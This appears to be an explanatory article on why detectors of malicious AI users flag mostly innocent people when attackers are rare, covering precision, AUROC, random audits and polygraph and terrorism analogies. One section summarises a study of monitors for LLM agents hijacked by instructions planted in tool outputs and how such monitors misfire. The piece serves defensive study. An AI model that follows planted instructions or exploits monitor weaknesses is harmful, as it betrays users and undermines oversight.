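# The base-rate problem in detecting malicious users of AI models

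## How AI providers look for misuse

Misuse detection is the search for people who use a computer system to do harm. With AI models, the provider conducts this search. Providers, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, run models and serve them to users through an app or a programming interface. Nearly all of their users mean no harm, but a very small number may be preparing a shooting, a bombing or the release of a pathogen. A provider that finds one of them can close the account or call the police. The base-rate problem is that, because such users are so rare, a detector that classifies almost everyone correctly can still flag far more innocent people than attackers.

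Computer scientists have published on misuse detection since the early 1980s, according to *The Future of Misuse Detection*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*. In 1983 the research institute SRI began work on a system that used statistical profiles of insiders' behaviour. SRI then built a second system around written rules, and later combined the two approaches. AI providers now use methods related to both, checking what a message contains and how an account behaves over time. The column lists "too many false positives and false negatives" among the field's lasting problems and predicts that they will persist as AI improves. It bases this judgement on long experience and offers no measurements, but the judgement is consistent with the arithmetic of rare events.

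### Who the provider is looking for

A serious attacker here means a user who intends grave real-world harm and is using the model to prepare it. Many other people type alarming things. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists some of them: people who ask about violent news, write fiction, study history, or express fear or anger. Others joke, test what the model will refuse, or break the provider's rules in ways that endanger nobody. The legitimate specialist, such as a virologist or security tester whose ordinary work resembles an attacker's preparation, may be the hardest to tell from an attacker.

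Providers also pursue offenders who mostly fall outside this definition. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. They included a crime group reportedly based in Cambodia and a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators. Operations like these tend to repeat the same activity many times, which gives investigators patterns to match. Someone preparing a single attack might leave only a dozen relevant messages, so success against scam networks is weak evidence about a provider's chances of finding a lone attacker.

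### Why there is a record to search

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Each exchange (one user message and the model's reply) normally passes through the provider's systems in readable form, because the model must process the text to answer it. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, by contrast, cannot read the messages it carries. The AI provider can also link each exchange to an account, a time and often a means of payment. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to use prompts to prevent "fraud, illegal activity, or misuse".

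An attacker who asks a hosted model for help puts part of the preparation in writing on someone else's computer. Using library books and a private notebook would leave much less for anyone to search.

A provider's records may show what a user discussed but not why. OpenAI concedes that a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing. An attacker can also avoid the provider altogether by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and running it on private hardware. Some records may also become less detailed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced Private Intelligence, a product that permits safety checks without storing content, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026). Software could still examine an exchange as it happens, but someone reviewing the case a week later would presumably have less to read.

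OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) still put ChatGPT above that number in December.

Figures for messages are older. The newest widely cited daily total is more than 3 billion. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* takes this company figure from the broadcaster CNBC, and Feedough, a statistics blog, dates it to August 2025. An earlier count of 2.5 billion, which appeared in July 2025 in Observador's *ChatGPT recebe mais de 2,5 mil milhões de pedidos diariamente* (2025), was still being cited in 2026 in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the average weekly user sent a little over four messages a day, or about 30 a week. At the same rate, 1.2 billion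 users would send about 5 billion a day.

That extrapolation could be too high or too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, but the hundreds of millions who have joined since 2025 may be lighter users. Someone who read one exchange a minute for eight hours would finish 480, so reading the published 3 billion from a single day would take more than six million such readers.

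### From a flag to an action

Providers therefore use software for the first check. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless or weapons-related, gives each exchange a score. A score above a chosen threshold raises a flag, an automated mark that the exchange or account may be malicious. Besides classifiers, OpenAI uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be harmful.

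The provider can then look beyond the exchange to the account. A question about how ventilation works in an underground station is ordinary, but it is more suspicious if the same account asked about toxic gases the week before. Account-level aggregation means judging a user by signals combined over many exchanges, sessions or linked accounts. OpenAI emphasizes this approach, and the threat report that Gizmodo covered describes the company's focus as "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

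Trained staff then read the material that the software has flagged, in context, and decide whether to dismiss the case, act on it or refer it for closer investigation. This is the first time a person considers what the user probably meant.

In the last stage, the provider takes action against the user. OpenAI describes disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. Reporting a user to the police or another authority is called a referral.

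Providers don't always follow this order strictly. One sufficiently alarming conversation can go to a reviewer without a long history behind it, though the reviewer will still look at the history. But each stage handles fewer cases than the one before and puts more effort into each. Engineers call a chain of detectors like this a cascade. A detector that needs little compute screens everything, and one that needs more examines only what the first flagged. This saves compute, but attackers missed by the first detector never reach the second, so the cascade as a whole cannot find a larger share of attackers than its first stage does.

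### Blocking a reply and identifying a user

Providers use similar software to stop models from giving harmful help and to identify dangerous users. These two jobs are easy to confuse, but OpenAI treats them separately. It trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to answer neutral questions about violence without operational detail. It monitors accounts through a different process, with different staff and consequences.

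Whether to block a reply depends on whether its text would be dangerous if it reached the wrong person, while identifying a malicious user requires judging that user's intention. The two judgments often differ. A virologist might ask for a laboratory procedure that the provider has decided to withhold from the general public. Blocking the reply is correct under that policy, even though the virologist is innocent. A man who plans to attack a building might ask for its opening hours. No sensible filter would withhold them, even though the question is part of his preparation. A provider could therefore block every dangerous reply without learning which users were attackers.

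Mistakes in filtering replies also have very different consequences from mistakes in identifying attackers. A user whose reply is wrongly blocked loses one answer, and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A user wrongly identified as an attacker can lose an account and any work that depended on it, or be visited by the police. When a filter misses a harmful reply, the attacker gains what that reply contained. When the provider fails to identify an attacker, the attacker keeps access and can go on asking, including for things the filter has already refused.

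A score that justifies blocking a reply may therefore not justify banning the user. A provider might reasonably block a reply on modest suspicion, even knowing that most of the people it inconveniences are harmless, but it would need much better evidence to ban any of them. It usually has more time to gather that evidence, because it has to make the blocking decision before or during the reply, while an investigation can cover weeks of history unless the danger looks immediate.

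Blocking still has problems at a scale of billions of exchanges. But a claim that a classifier stops most harmful replies is about the text of those replies, not how many attackers the provider has found.

### Four possible outcomes

To measure how well a detector identifies attackers, suppose it examines 1,000 users, 100 of whom are serious attackers. This proportion is unrealistically high, but it keeps the numbers whole.

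| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers | 90 (correctly flagged) | 10 (missed) | 100 |
| Innocent users | 9 (wrongly flagged) | 891 (correctly left alone) | 900 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all users who are malicious, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious users whom the detector flags, 90 in 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent users whom the detector flags, 9 in 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged users who are malicious, 90 in 99, or about 91%.

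The false positive rate and precision are the two measures people most often confuse. The false positive rate is the share of innocent users who are flagged, while precision is the share of flagged users who are attackers. In the table, the nine wrongly flagged users make up 1% of innocent users but about 9% of flagged users. If the same detector examined a population with fewer attackers, a much larger share of its flags would be wrong, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate that share.

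Overall accuracy can be misleading. This detector judges 981 of the 1,000 users correctly, an accuracy of 98.1%. A detector that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate here but find no attackers, and its accuracy would rise as attackers became rarer.

The rows of any such table for a real service depend on who counts as malicious. In this table, users who break the rules but threaten nobody belong with the innocent, because the search is for serious attackers. A provider that counted every rule violation as a correct flag could report far higher precision from the same flags, and both figures would be correct under their own definitions.

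The table also requires knowing which of the 1,000 people are attackers. A provider can investigate the 99 people it flagged to estimate its precision, but the ten attackers it missed are among the 901 people nobody examined. The provider therefore can't calculate its detection rate or the base rate directly from its own case files, and has to estimate them by other means.

### Exchanges, accounts and people

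A base rate also needs a unit. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* gives two OpenAI figures with different units. The search figure counts every question that triggers a web search, so one conversation can add several, while the weekly user figure counts people. The base rate of misuse similarly depends on the unit, because one attacker can send many requests.

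The base rate of misuse depends on whether a provider counts people, accounts or messages. Suppose 1,000 people each send 30 messages in a week. One is a serious attacker, who splits his messages between two accounts and devotes three of those messages to his plan. The others have one account each. The base rate is then 1 in 1,000 people, 2 in 1,001 accounts (about 1 in 500), or 3 in 30,000 messages (1 in 10,000).

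Accounts are the easiest thing for a provider to count, but they don't correspond well to people. One person can open several accounts. A company's account may cover its whole workforce, and a developer who builds an app on the provider's API may pass along messages from thousands of customers whom the provider cannot tell apart. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes enterprise use from its statistics on individuals because institutions, rather than individuals, generally manage those accounts. Mediasat reports that Anthropic disclosed having about 40 million customers, but the disclosure does not separate consumers from businesses, so it is not a direct count of the people using Claude.

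Exchanges are also becoming harder to divide into prompts and responses. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents introduced in September 2026, act without waiting for a prompt, so a long run of activity may follow from very little user input.

Error rates, like base rates, depend on whether the unit is an exchange or a user. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent exchanges at random, an innocent user who sends 30 messages a week has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag that week. Real errors are probably not random. A virologist, for example, asks about viruses every working day, so false flags are likely to concentrate among a smaller group of users, many of them specialists, who look more suspicious with each flag.

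## Why most flags are false when attackers are rare

The detector in the table of 1,000 users had a precision of about 91%, but one user in ten was an attacker. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far precision falls when attackers are rarer.

### Calculating precision

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Among N users there are b × N attackers, and the detector flags d × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N users are innocent, and the detector flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the flagged attackers by all flagged users gives the precision, and N cancels out:

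precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With b = 0.1, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the share of flags that are correct is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.009), or 0.91. As b shrinks towards zero, so does b × d, but (1 − b) × f stays close to f because nearly everyone is innocent, so below a certain base rate, false flags outnumber correct ones.

The theorem is often easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing flagged attackers by flagged innocent users, instead of by all flagged users, gives:

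odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, d ÷ f, is how many times more likely a flag is for an attacker than for an innocent user. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 90 gives 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which is again a probability of 91%.

A provider can raise the likelihood ratio by building a better detector. The odds before the flag describe the users, so the provider can raise them only by searching a group in which attackers are more common.

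### One billion users and 100 attackers

Suppose a provider serves 1 billion users, slightly fewer than use ChatGPT each week, and 100 of them are serious attackers. Nobody has counted such attackers, so the 100 is illustrative. The provider screens each user once, and the screen flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else.

The detector flags 90 of the 100 attackers and 0.1% of the other 999,999,900 users, which is about 1,000,000 innocent people. Precision is therefore about 0.009%, or one attacker in roughly 11,000 flags. Multiplying the odds before the flag, 1 to 10 million, by the likelihood ratio of 900 (0.9 ÷ 0.001) gives the same result, odds of about 1 to 11,000 that a flagged user is an attacker.

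This detector judges 99.9% of users correctly, but the probability that a flagged user is an attacker also depends on how rare attackers are. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore that rarity and judge the evidence by the quality of the test alone, for example by concluding that a flagged user is 99.9% likely to be an attacker.

For even half of the flagged users to be attackers, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 innocent people. That would require a false positive rate of about 9 in 100 million, some 11,000 times lower than the one assumed here. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate was this low, a provider would have to test it on about 33 million users known to be innocent without a single false flag.

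The number of attackers could be far from 100, so the following table varies it while keeping the billion users and the same detector.

| Attackers | Base rate | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 90,000,000 | 900,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 | 999,000 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
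| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 90 | about 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 9 | about 1,000,000 | 0.0009% |

The number of innocent people flagged hardly changes from row to row. Even if there were 10,000 attackers, a hundred times the assumed number, more than 99% of flags would be false. The conclusion that most flags are wrong doesn't depend on the exact number of attackers, though that number matters a great deal for other purposes.

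Raising the detection rate does little for precision. At a detection rate of 100%, the provider would flag ten more attackers, which could save many lives, but the share of flags that are correct would rise only from one in 11,000 to about one in 10,000. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise that share to about one in 1,100.

A user that the detector doesn't flag has about a 1 in 100 million chance of being an attacker. But the chance was only 1 in 10 million before the screening, so the provider has learned little of practical use about any one of these users.

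### Why a common summary score hides the problem

Researchers often describe a detector with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold for flagging a user. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent users. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent user, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every attacker scores above every innocent user.

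The base rate does not affect AUROC, because the detection rate depends only on attackers and the false positive rate only on innocent users. If the detector in the billion-user example gave just two scores, flag and no flag, its AUROC would be about 0.95 with either 100 million attackers or 100. But 99% of flags would be correct in the first case and almost none in the second.

AUROC also covers every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a provider with a billion users could only consider the very lowest. Rates below 0.1% contribute at most 0.001 to the area because they take up a thousandth of the curve's width. A detector could catch no attackers at those rates and still have an AUROC as high as 0.999.

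### A test on hijacked agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on a related problem. An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as email clients and payment services. An attacker can redirect the agent by planting instructions in what a tool returns, such as the text of an email. The detectors search records of finished sessions for signs of hijacking. Their precision depends on the base rate in the same way, although the attacker here is not the user.

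An audit of eleven earlier evaluations found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share to test what happens when attacks are rare.

For their own tests, they used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. They trained several detectors on part of it and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They then ran the detectors on 831 attacked and 825 innocent sessions kept apart for testing, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what their precision would be if attacks were rarer.

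One detector, a simple statistical model called a logistic regression, used the tools an agent had called and features of its behaviour such as session length. Its AUROC was 0.879. It flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions and 19.2% of innocent ones, which would give a precision of about 0.80 if the two kinds were equally common. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, precision was 0.076, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1% it was 0.0040, or one correct alert in 250, though the test set could only support estimates for attack rates of 1% to 10%. The detector's likelihood ratio is only about 4, so at the base rate of the billion-user example, one flag in 2.5 million would be correct.

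The study also shows that detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ greatly in how often they flag innocent sessions. On a second benchmark, Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. The AUROC was 0.930 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But under the prompt's rule for raising an alert, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of innocent sessions and the Claude version flagged 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, this gave the Llama version a precision of 0.096 and the Claude version 0.320. The Claude version's precision is uncertain because the benchmark had only 392 innocent sessions (the 95% interval runs from 0.203 to 0.591), and on AgentDrift it was only 0.054.

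Precision also depended on which innocent sessions the detector examined. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", innocent sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary innocent sessions but 38.7% of these. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 with only ordinary innocent sessions, 0.076 with the mixture in the test set, and 0.039 with only hard negatives. A provider with many legitimate specialists among its users could therefore have much lower precision than one with few, even with the same detector and share of attackers.

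One detector in the study read the full text of each session and largely learned quirks of how the sessions were generated. The word "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of ordinary innocent training sessions and under 5% of attacked ones. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 innocent sessions, but it did no better than chance on the second benchmark. Even if the first result is taken at face value, no false flags in 825 sessions is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.4%, which would mean flagging 4 million innocent people in a population of a billion.

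The study tested mostly simple detectors on artificial data, against attackers who did not adapt to them. It does not estimate how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's classifiers work, but it shows that a detector can score well on a balanced test and still produce mostly false alerts at a 2% attack rate, which is 200,000 times the base rate in the billion-user example.

### From psychological tests to terrorism

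Psychologists were discussing the base-rate problem by the 1950s. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, examined tests that clinicians used to classify patients. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone. A test for a rare condition therefore has to be right more often than a clinician who never diagnoses it.

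The detector in the billion-user example fails this standard. It makes 1,000,010 errors, while declaring everyone innocent would make only 100. A detector makes fewer errors than declaring everyone innocent only when more than half of its flags are correct. But counting errors this way treats a missed attacker and a wrongly flagged customer as equally bad, which few people would accept when the attacker is planning a massacre.

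Computer security researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to detect break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a few dozen users whose computers wrote 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records were connected with an intrusion. If a system detected every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it detected only 70% of intrusions and wrongly flagged records at the same rate, 58% would be real. But if it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it detected every intrusion.

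Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate was the limiting factor in intrusion detection. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. His rates were assumptions, though he took the figure of ten records per intrusion from an earlier study of system logs. His assumed base rate was 200 times that of 100 attackers among a billion users.

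The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the argument to a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed a lie detector with an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90, which is higher than the Council thought the polygraph could achieve. With the threshold set to catch 80% of spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees would fail the test. With a stricter threshold for flagging someone, 2 spies and 39 loyal employees would fail. The test would then classify over 99.5% of employees correctly but miss 8 of the 10 spies.

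The National Research Council compared a workforce in which one employee in 1,000 was a spy with a group of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Assuming the test was equally accurate for both groups, between 83% and 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold, while between 95% and 99.5% of the employees who failed would be innocent. The Council found that the base rate affected the number of false positives per spy far more than accuracy or the threshold did. Evidence that a test works on suspects is therefore a poor reason to use it on a whole workforce. Even the assumed rate of one spy in 1,000 employees may be too high, since the Council counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history.

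After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies considered searching records of the whole population for signs of terrorism. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argued against this. It cited the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's calculation that a 99% accurate search of nearly 300 million people for the 19 hijackers would identify about 3 million potential terrorists. Investigating them all would be impractical, divert staff from real leads and intrude on millions of innocent people. Jonas and Harper preferred to trace the connections of known suspects, since two of the hijackers were already on a government watchlist before the attacks.

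An expert committee that included Charles Vest, the former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later reached a similar view. According to Reason (2009), the committee objected to scanning the general population for suspicious patterns, not to data mining aimed at particular suspects. It wrote that policy would be much simpler if a system could automatically find terrorists' digital tracks and monitor only them, but that "it is not possible to do so."

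### Is a search with low precision useless?

Jonas and Harper concluded that so many false positives would make the results "essentially useless", unless investigators could first narrow the search to data in which terrorists were known to be common. That conclusion needs more support than the arithmetic, which gives only the share of flags that are wrong. The harm done by a wrong flag depends on what happens after it is raised.

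Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, replied to them the following month in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). He accepted the arithmetic and gave his own example. If 3,000 of 300 million people were terrorists, a search with 99.9% accuracy would correctly flag 2,997 people and wrongly flag 299,997. He objected to the assumption that the search would stop there and that everyone flagged would suffer for it, because he thought a flag should only justify the next check. About one in 100 of those flagged would be a terrorist, compared with one in 100,000 of the population, so the next check would start from much better odds.

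He proposed judging such a search by its "lift", the rate of true cases among the people selected divided by the rate in the whole population. In the billion-user example the lift is about 900, so a flagged user is that many times more likely to be an attacker than a user picked at random, though still very unlikely to be one. A provider with the staff to examine only some of its users should start with the flagged ones.

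One of Jonas and Harper's own examples also has very high lift. In the days after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched for possible terrorists and produced a list of 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. That is roughly 66,000 times the rate at which hijackers occurred in the population, though Jonas and Harper stressed that more than 99% of the list was wrong. The more serious weakness, which they also pointed out, is that Asher made the list after the attacks, when the hijackers and their methods were known, so it is poor evidence that anyone could have made such a list beforehand. Asher's criteria also included ethnicity and religion, so the burden of his false positives fell on innocent Muslims.

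Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what each flag leads to. Suppose that in the billion-user example a flag only starts another automated check, which costs ten cents. The provider would spend about $100,000, or $1,100 for each of the 90 attackers sent to the next stage. If the flag led to an automatic ban instead, about a million innocent people would lose their accounts along with the 90 attackers. The precision is the same in both cases, but only the first policy is easy to defend. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar choice in computer security. Acting on every alarm is too costly, and ignoring alarms makes the system pointless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" that lie between the two.

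Taipale's reply works only if a good further check exists. The National Research Council noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but those tests are either far more accurate than the polygraph or followed by a better test. It found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never by itself to action against the employee. The Council thought screening might deter some spies or prompt confessions because people believe it works, but warned that the same belief could make agencies careless about other precautions.

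After a flag, an AI provider can examine more than a polygraph operator can, including the rest of the conversation and the account's history. But Taipale was too optimistic for this setting in one respect. He reported research models in which several stages of screening removed most false positives and missed almost no terrorists. Those models found terrorists missed at first by following their links to others already found, and a person who plans an attack alone may have no such links. Taipale himself said the approach worked best for closely connected groups, and that only further research on real systems could show whether the remaining drawbacks were acceptable.

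Jonas and Harper also raised an objection that does not depend on the base rate. Companies can learn to recognise credit card fraud from thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so there may be no reliable pattern to learn. If so, a detector will flag terrorists hardly more often than anyone else (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and further checks of the same kind will not help. Taipale answered that investigators can look for more common activities that precede attacks, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and surveillance of targets. A provider can likewise look for requests that would help someone carry out an attack, and can write test examples without waiting for real attacks. Such examples can show whether a detector recognises dangerous requests, but they are weaker evidence that it can tell an attacker from a novelist or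 a virologist who asks about the same things.

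## How many serious attackers there are among the users

The 100 serious attackers in the billion-user example were an assumption. A provider can't get the real number from its case files, but it can put rough limits on it. Past attacks give some idea of how few people carry one out, and an audit of randomly chosen accounts can put an upper limit on how common attackers are.

### Published counts, from common to rare

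The largest published count of serious misuse concerns child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) between January and June 2026, which NCMEC passes to the police. US law requires companies to report this material once they know about it. It is also easier to recognise than a plan for an attack. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes using hash-matching and a classifier on uploaded files. A match with a known image is strong evidence, and nothing similar exists for detecting someone planning a bombing.

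Scam and influence networks number in the dozens. OpenAI's earlier total was more than 40, and it has since added others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven cases, including a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that was probably defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants, and Fortune's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts* (2026) reports another ban in August. Anthropic publishes similar case studies, but neither company's case studies are a complete count.

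A "network" is also awkward to count. One of the seven cases involved a single account, but its user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, described an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the operation apparently went ahead without its help.

Attempts at mass killing are far rarer. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, reports a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small. That is at most about one a year.

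This figure allows a very rough estimate of how many would-be attackers use ChatGPT. Suppose that for every biological attack, 100 people prepare seriously and then give up, fail or get caught. There would then be about 100 such people in the world each year. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about one person in seven, so if would-be attackers are as likely as anyone else to use it, about 14 of them do. The multiplier of 100 is a guess. A multiplier of 10 would give one or two users, and 1,000 would give about 140.

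This covers only biological attacks. Shootings and bombings are much more common, so the number of serious attackers of every kind is presumably higher. The historical record also almost entirely predates AI chatbots. If AI models make an attack seem easier, more people may try.

### Why the number caught is not the number present

OpenAI's child-protection figures show how much a count can change for reasons that have little to do with the number of offenders. OpenAI filed 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. Reports rose 79-fold while content rose only 23-fold, so the apparent growth depends heavily on whether one counts reports or pieces of content.

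Neither figure counts offenders, because the company may file several reports about one user or one image, and it files supplementary reports when it learns more about an especially serious case. Growth in the number of users can't explain most of the rise. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 79-fold growth would mean it had only about 9 million a year before, but it had many times that. According to the news site TechStory, OpenAI attributed the rise to user growth, greater capacity for reviewing cases, and new ways of uploading images. The last two would increase the count even if the share of offenders stayed the same.

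A change in the law can do the same. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in a year, partly because a 2024 law required companies to report it for the first time.

Amazon is the extreme case of reports that do not reflect misuse by users. NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models. When Amazon had people review the 1,098,047 items, they confirmed 4,376 and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives. The company retracted those reports.

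Before that retraction, a researcher writing on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society complained that neither a New York Times article nor a blog post from NCMEC had explained what the rising total meant. Without Amazon's submissions, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. Just over 7,000 of these concerned users who had made or possessed it, so the great majority must have been about attempts. The term "AI-related reports" covers all of these counts, which range from 7,000 to 1.5 million.

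A provider might instead try to estimate the base rate from its flags by subtracting the false ones. The share of users that a detector flags, s, is made up of flagged attackers and flagged innocent users:

s = b × d + (1 − b) × f

where b, d and f are the base rate, detection rate and false positive rate, as before. Rearranging gives b = (s − f) ÷ (d − f). This works well when the condition is common. In the billion-user example, however, the detector raises about 1,000,090 flags, and only 90 of them are for attackers. If the provider believed that its false positive rate was 0.0999% when it was really 0.1%, it would estimate about 1,200 attackers instead of 100. If it believed the rate was 0.1001%, it would estimate a negative number. No provider is likely to know its false positive rate to anything like the necessary precision.

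### Auditing accounts at random

A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the detector. Reviewers choose accounts at random, read them and count how many belong to serious attackers. Attackers are so rare that the reviewers will almost certainly find none, but that result still puts an upper limit on how common attackers are likely to be.

Suppose the true share of attackers is p and the reviewers read n accounts. The chance that they find no attacker is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is very close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if the reviewers find no attacker in n accounts, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

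| Accounts read, no attacker found | Upper bound on the base rate | Attackers possible among 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

At ten minutes an account, reading 30 million accounts would take 5 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,500 people. An audit of 30,000 randomly chosen accounts is more realistic for a large company and would take 5,000 hours. If there were 100 attackers, the audit would have about a 90% chance of finding none, and the provider could then conclude only that there were probably fewer than 3,000. That would still be enough to confirm that nearly all of the example detector's flags are false.

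The rule holds only if every account has the same chance of selection. The bound doesn't cover accounts the provider can't read, perhaps because a business customer has arranged for it to store nothing. The rule also requires reviewers to recognise every attacker whose account they read. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If attackers' accounts look entirely ordinary, an audit of any size will find none, and finding none doesn't show that attackers are rare.

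A language model could do the reading for much less money. But if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent accounts, it would flag 30,000 of the 30 million, and people would have to read those. Any attackers it missed would loosen the bound, just as a human reviewer's mistakes would.

An audit could also sample single exchanges instead of accounts. Suppose each of the 100 attackers has three relevant exchanges a week, while the billion users have 30 exchanges each. One exchange in 100 million is then relevant, so an audit would need 300 million exchanges to reach the corresponding bound. That is less text than 30 million complete accounts, but a reviewer who sees one exchange without its context is less likely to recognise an attacker. Both kinds of audit also require the provider to read the conversations of people it has no reason to suspect.

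### Looking harder where scores are high

A provider can make better use of its reviewers by sampling more accounts from the groups where it expects attackers. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each case. If reviewers read one in ten accounts in a group, each attacker they find there counts as ten in the estimate.

Suppose a risk score puts 1 million of the billion accounts in a high-score group, and reviewers read 100,000 accounts from that group and 100,000 from the rest.

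| Group | Accounts | Read | Attackers found | Estimated attackers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 1 million | 100,000 | 9 | 90 | about 40 to 170 |
| Everyone else | 999 million | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 30,000 |

The first estimate is quite good, whereas a purely random audit of 200,000 accounts would probably have found no attackers. But the estimate for everyone else is very uncertain, because finding no attackers in a sample of 100,000 accounts is compatible with as many as 30,000 in a group of 999 million. If reviewers had found just one attacker in that sample, that person would have counted as 9,990 and raised the total estimate from 90 to about 10,000.

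Using more groups keeps any single case from counting for so much. For example, the provider could divide accounts into ten bands by risk score and read fewer in each lower band. The method works even if the scores are wrong, as long as every account has a known chance of selection greater than zero, though bad scores make the estimate less precise. If the provider reads only high-scoring accounts, it learns nothing about the attackers its detector misses, because those attackers have low scores.

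### Comparing two detectors

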